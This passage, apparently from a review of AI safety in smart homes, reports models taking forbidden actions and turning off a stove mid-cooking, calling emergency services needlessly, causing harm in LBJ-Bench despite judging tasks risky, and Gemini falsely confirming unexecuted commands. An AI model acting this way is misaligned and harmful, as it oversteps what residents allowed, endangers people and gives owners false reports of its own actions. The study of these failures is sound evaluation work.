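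But Astra also called the emergency services over a faulty smoke sensor, which is far worse than spoiling a meal. Owners might also disconnect an assistant that keeps turning off the stove, as they do with smoke alarms. There were also only six runs, covering only three kinds of danger.

After switching off the stove, Astra called the emergency services for the fire but not for the overheating oil, a distinction that a relay could not make. It needed images to make such distinctions. When the researchers removed the robot, it called for both, and when they removed all images, it called because a resident was asleep in bed.

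ElMallah and colleagues also tried Gemma in ten other simulated homes, which is the most direct test of unfamiliar surroundings. Gemma succeeded in 42 percent of 174 combinations of home and task, compared with 60 percent for the same mix of tasks in the original house. It took forbidden actions in 15 runs in the other homes but in none in the original house, and it turned off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes where the researchers ran that task. The comparison uses only one run of each task in the original house, so luck may explain part of the drop. The researchers didn't try Astra in the other homes, so the comparison provides little evidence about it.

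The simulator stops the clock while a model computes its answer. Astra typically needed 5 seconds of computing time before it intervened, while Sonnet needed 39 seconds and Qwen needed 89. The leak releases 40 litres a minute and the task allows 60 litres in total, so a model has 90 seconds to shut off the water. When the researchers included computing time, one of Qwen's successes became a failure.

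Astra's 40 runs cost about $28, or 70 cents each, and Gemma's cost about 2 cents each. A company could afford to use either model for an occasional alarm, but could hardly afford to have it interpret every reading from a million heaters.

### Seeing the danger and acting anyway

A model may identify an action as dangerous and still do it. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with LBJ-Bench, which has 91 hazardous scenes on a simulated table. In one, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should refuse. Another 12 scenes require similar movements with nothing at risk, to show whether a model that does no harm is avoiding the danger or is just unable to perform the movements.

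Twelve language models controlled a robot arm in these scenes and received each hazardous instruction in three wordings. The simulator recorded harm if the objects reached a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box resting on a lit burner. In a separate test, the models received the same scenes and instructions but only had to answer whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. The table shows results for six of the models and the average for all twelve.

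| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Failed for other reasons | Caused harm | Harm as a share of refusals and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 4% | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 2% | 26% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 4% | 39% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 24% | 63% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94% | 0% | 84% | 16% | 100% |
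| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93% | 3% | 94% | 3% | 47% |
| All twelve | 87% | 27% | 35% | 37% | 58% |

Qwen caused the least harm, but only because it could rarely complete a task. The last column leaves out the failed runs to give a rough idea of what might happen if such models became more skilful but no more careful. In that column, Argon and Fable look safest, though each caused harm in about a quarter of the remaining runs.

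Models did worst when only the image showed the danger, causing harm in 50 percent of runs, compared with 25 percent when the original instruction stated it. The hardest category was poisoning, with harm in 61 percent of runs. These tasks looked much less alarming than ones involving a knife, since the robot only had to leave medicine or a cleaning product beside food or within reach of a baby or kitten.

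In 49 percent of the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard in its written comments. The models wrote these comments after acting, so they are an imperfect guide to what went wrong. In two-thirds of Fable's harmful runs, however, it noted a danger and tried to work around it, for example by putting medicine beside a baby while keeping the arm away from the baby.

A reminder in the models' standing instructions that the people and animals were living beings cut the harm rate from 37 to 30 percent. A stronger safeguard would be to ask the model about the risk first and let it act only if it identifies none. If Astra's answers stayed the same, this check would let through only 11 percent of the hazardous instructions, compared with the 39 percent of runs in which Astra caused harm.

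Chang and colleagues did not try this. They asked about risk only for hazardous instructions, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100 percent. ElMallah and colleagues cite an earlier test, SmartBench, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 78 percent of normal household logs as abnormal. That model is now old, but the result shows why a maker would need to measure false alarms before relying on such a check. The same model would also be checking its own actions, so the check would miss any hazard the model failed to recognise.

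Chang and colleagues also tested eight models trained specifically to output arm movements. These models almost never refused. Like Qwen, they did little harm, mainly because they could do few of the tasks. After the researchers trained one of them on harmless demonstrations of similar movements, its harm rate rose from 19 to 35 percent.

The best general language models can already control a simulated robot arm without special training. When Fable did not refuse on safety grounds in LBJ-Bench, it caused the harm in more than 90% of runs, so makers can't rely on models being too clumsy to cause harm.

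### Everyday commands and automations

Most requests at home involve no hazard, and language models handle the simple ones well. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 13 models in *SMH-Bench*, completed 85 percent of the 1,100 tasks when it could query the devices itself. It got 94 percent of single commands right but only 64 percent of automations, which are rules that the home carries out later. When the researchers instead gave it a full description of the home in advance, it scored 95 percent in small flats and 84 percent in the home with 135 devices. Developers have since released stronger models.

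Mistakes in automations matter more because nobody may be watching when the rule runs. Suppose an owner asks for the heater to turn off when everyone is out, and the model writes a rule that turns it off after 30 minutes without movement. The rule would seem to work during the day but would turn off the heat every night while the owner slept.

Equipment failures seem harder still. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested six cheaper models on 25 cases involving problems such as power cuts, cloud outages, disagreeing sensors and threats to life. They scored the models' commands against a reference answer, with 100 for a perfect match. The best average was about 49, with a margin of error of 10 points, while the best score on ordinary requests involving several devices was about 90. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because a power cut can have several sensible responses and only one matches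 the reference.

Language models can also help test a smart home by playing its residents. In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) simulated a room with seven devices and six years of real weather. Every half hour, a language model playing the resident chose new settings. Software checked every minute for violations of ten rules, such as never running the heater and the air conditioner together. Four of the rules were violated at some point without a simulated resident, and adding one made violations of all ten more frequent.

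A maker could use this method to find dangerous combinations of settings before sale. But the three models date from 2023, and some of their choices may be mistakes that no resident would make. One sample answer that the researchers gave the models to imitate gives the same room two temperatures, 0 °C and 16 °C. Li and colleagues would need records from real residents to tell which violations reflect human behaviour.

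### Consistency

An owner expects the same request to work every night, however they phrase it. Chang and colleagues tested wording by replacing the names of dangerous objects with vague descriptions, such as "the brown shape". Argon, Fable and Astra still refused at least 92 percent of the tasks they had refused in the original wording, but Luna refused only 36 percent of those it had refused before.

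A test with only the original wording would therefore have overstated how careful Luna is. But each model received each wording of a scene only once, so chance may explain part of the drop.

HomeLoop ran 20 tasks twice, with almost nothing changed between runs. Sonnet passed one run and failed the other on six tasks. Astra got the same result both times on every task, including the eight it failed. Consistent failures are easier to find in testing, and a maker can then stop using the model for those tasks.

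### Gemini in people's homes

Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home already use language models to control household devices. In early September 2026, owners of smartwatches that run Google's software found that Gemini could no longer control their smart homes. *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Gemini said it had carried out commands when nothing had happened. One owner had the problem with lights, air conditioning and a vacuum cleaner. The same requests worked from phones and smart speakers, so the fault was probably in the connection between the watch and the home rather than in how the model interpreted requests.

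Two weeks after McNeal's report, Google had said the fault was fixed. But Horne (2026) reported in *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* that Gemini was refusing to control some drivers' homes from the car, although it had done so for months.

A refusal is usually safer than a false confirmation, because someone who hears a refusal can get up and press the switch instead of going to sleep believing the job is done. The harm from a false confirmation depends on the device and on what else protects the household. If the assistant wrongly confirms that it has turned off a lamp, the owner wastes some electricity. The same is true of the heater as long as its 90 °C switch works. But if a frail person asks for heat on a freezing night and the assistant wrongly confirms that the heater is on, nothing in the heater will turn it on.

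Google's other recent faults were mostly inconvenient. Some speakers picked up Gemini's own voice and treated it as a new request, which led to duplicate timers (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?*). Lights with non-English names stopped responding to voice commands (Keverenge, 2026, *Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs*). Fixes in October were meant to stop Gemini from saying it had misunderstood a command when nobody had given one (Schenck, 2026, *Google is cleaning up Home’s messiest bugs*). Another round in November was meant to improve how Gemini handles complex commands (Keverenge, 2026, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands*).

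Some problems with these products are not caused by language models. For several days in August, some Google devices ignored requests to set an alarm. Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home made users say the weirdest thing to set an alarm*, reports that the bug affected the older Google Assistant as well as Gemini. A missed alarm is a nuisance for most people but could be dangerous for someone who has to take medicine at a set time.

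These accounts come largely from people who complained online. They show which faults can occur, but not how often they occur or whether Alexa+ is any more reliable.

### Simulated scores and real homes

HomeLoop, LBJ-Bench and SMH-Bench all ran in simulation, and none of them establishes how well its scores predict behaviour in real homes. Some features of the simulators make the models look better than they might be at home. HomeLoop's object detector, for example, takes its labels from the simulator, so it doesn't mistake one object for another. Other features make the models look worse than they might be, such as requests to put a frying pan on a baby, which would be rare in real homes. Models may also treat a simulated scene as unreal. Chang and colleagues had to tell them that everything in the images was real, because otherwise they often called the baby a doll before acting.

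The 37 percent harm rate is therefore not an estimate of how often a household robot would hurt someone. The ranking of the models may be more reliable. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test, image classifiers' accuracy fell but their ranking hardly changed. Testing whether this also holds for household controllers would require running the same models in real homes.

The benchmarks are also too small to measure rare failures well. By the 3/*n* rule, a perfect score on all 1,100 SMH-Bench tasks would put the error rate below about one in 370. At that rate, a household that gives ten commands a day could still see a mistake about every five weeks.

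Companies that run both the assistant and the devices could collect much better evidence. They could compare each spoken confirmation with the device's own record and count how often the two differ. They could also count how often a fixed limit overrides the model and how often people reverse a command within a minute, which often means the model misread the request.

The counts would need to separate dangerous mistakes from annoying ones. Suppose 10 million homes each give ten commands a day, the assistant wrongly confirms one command in 100,000, and one in 1,000 of those errors involves a device that could hurt someone. That makes 1,000 false confirmations a day, one of them dangerous. A company that tracked only the total could halve it by fixing errors with harmless devices such as lamps, without preventing the dangerous one.

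Researchers would need to compare similar homes with each kind of controller to find out whether language models cope better than narrow models. They would need to analyse power cuts, sensor faults and unusually cold nights separately from normal operation, because this is where a general model is supposed to have the advantage. Such events are rare in any one home, so a useful comparison would probably need many thousands of homes and at least one winter.
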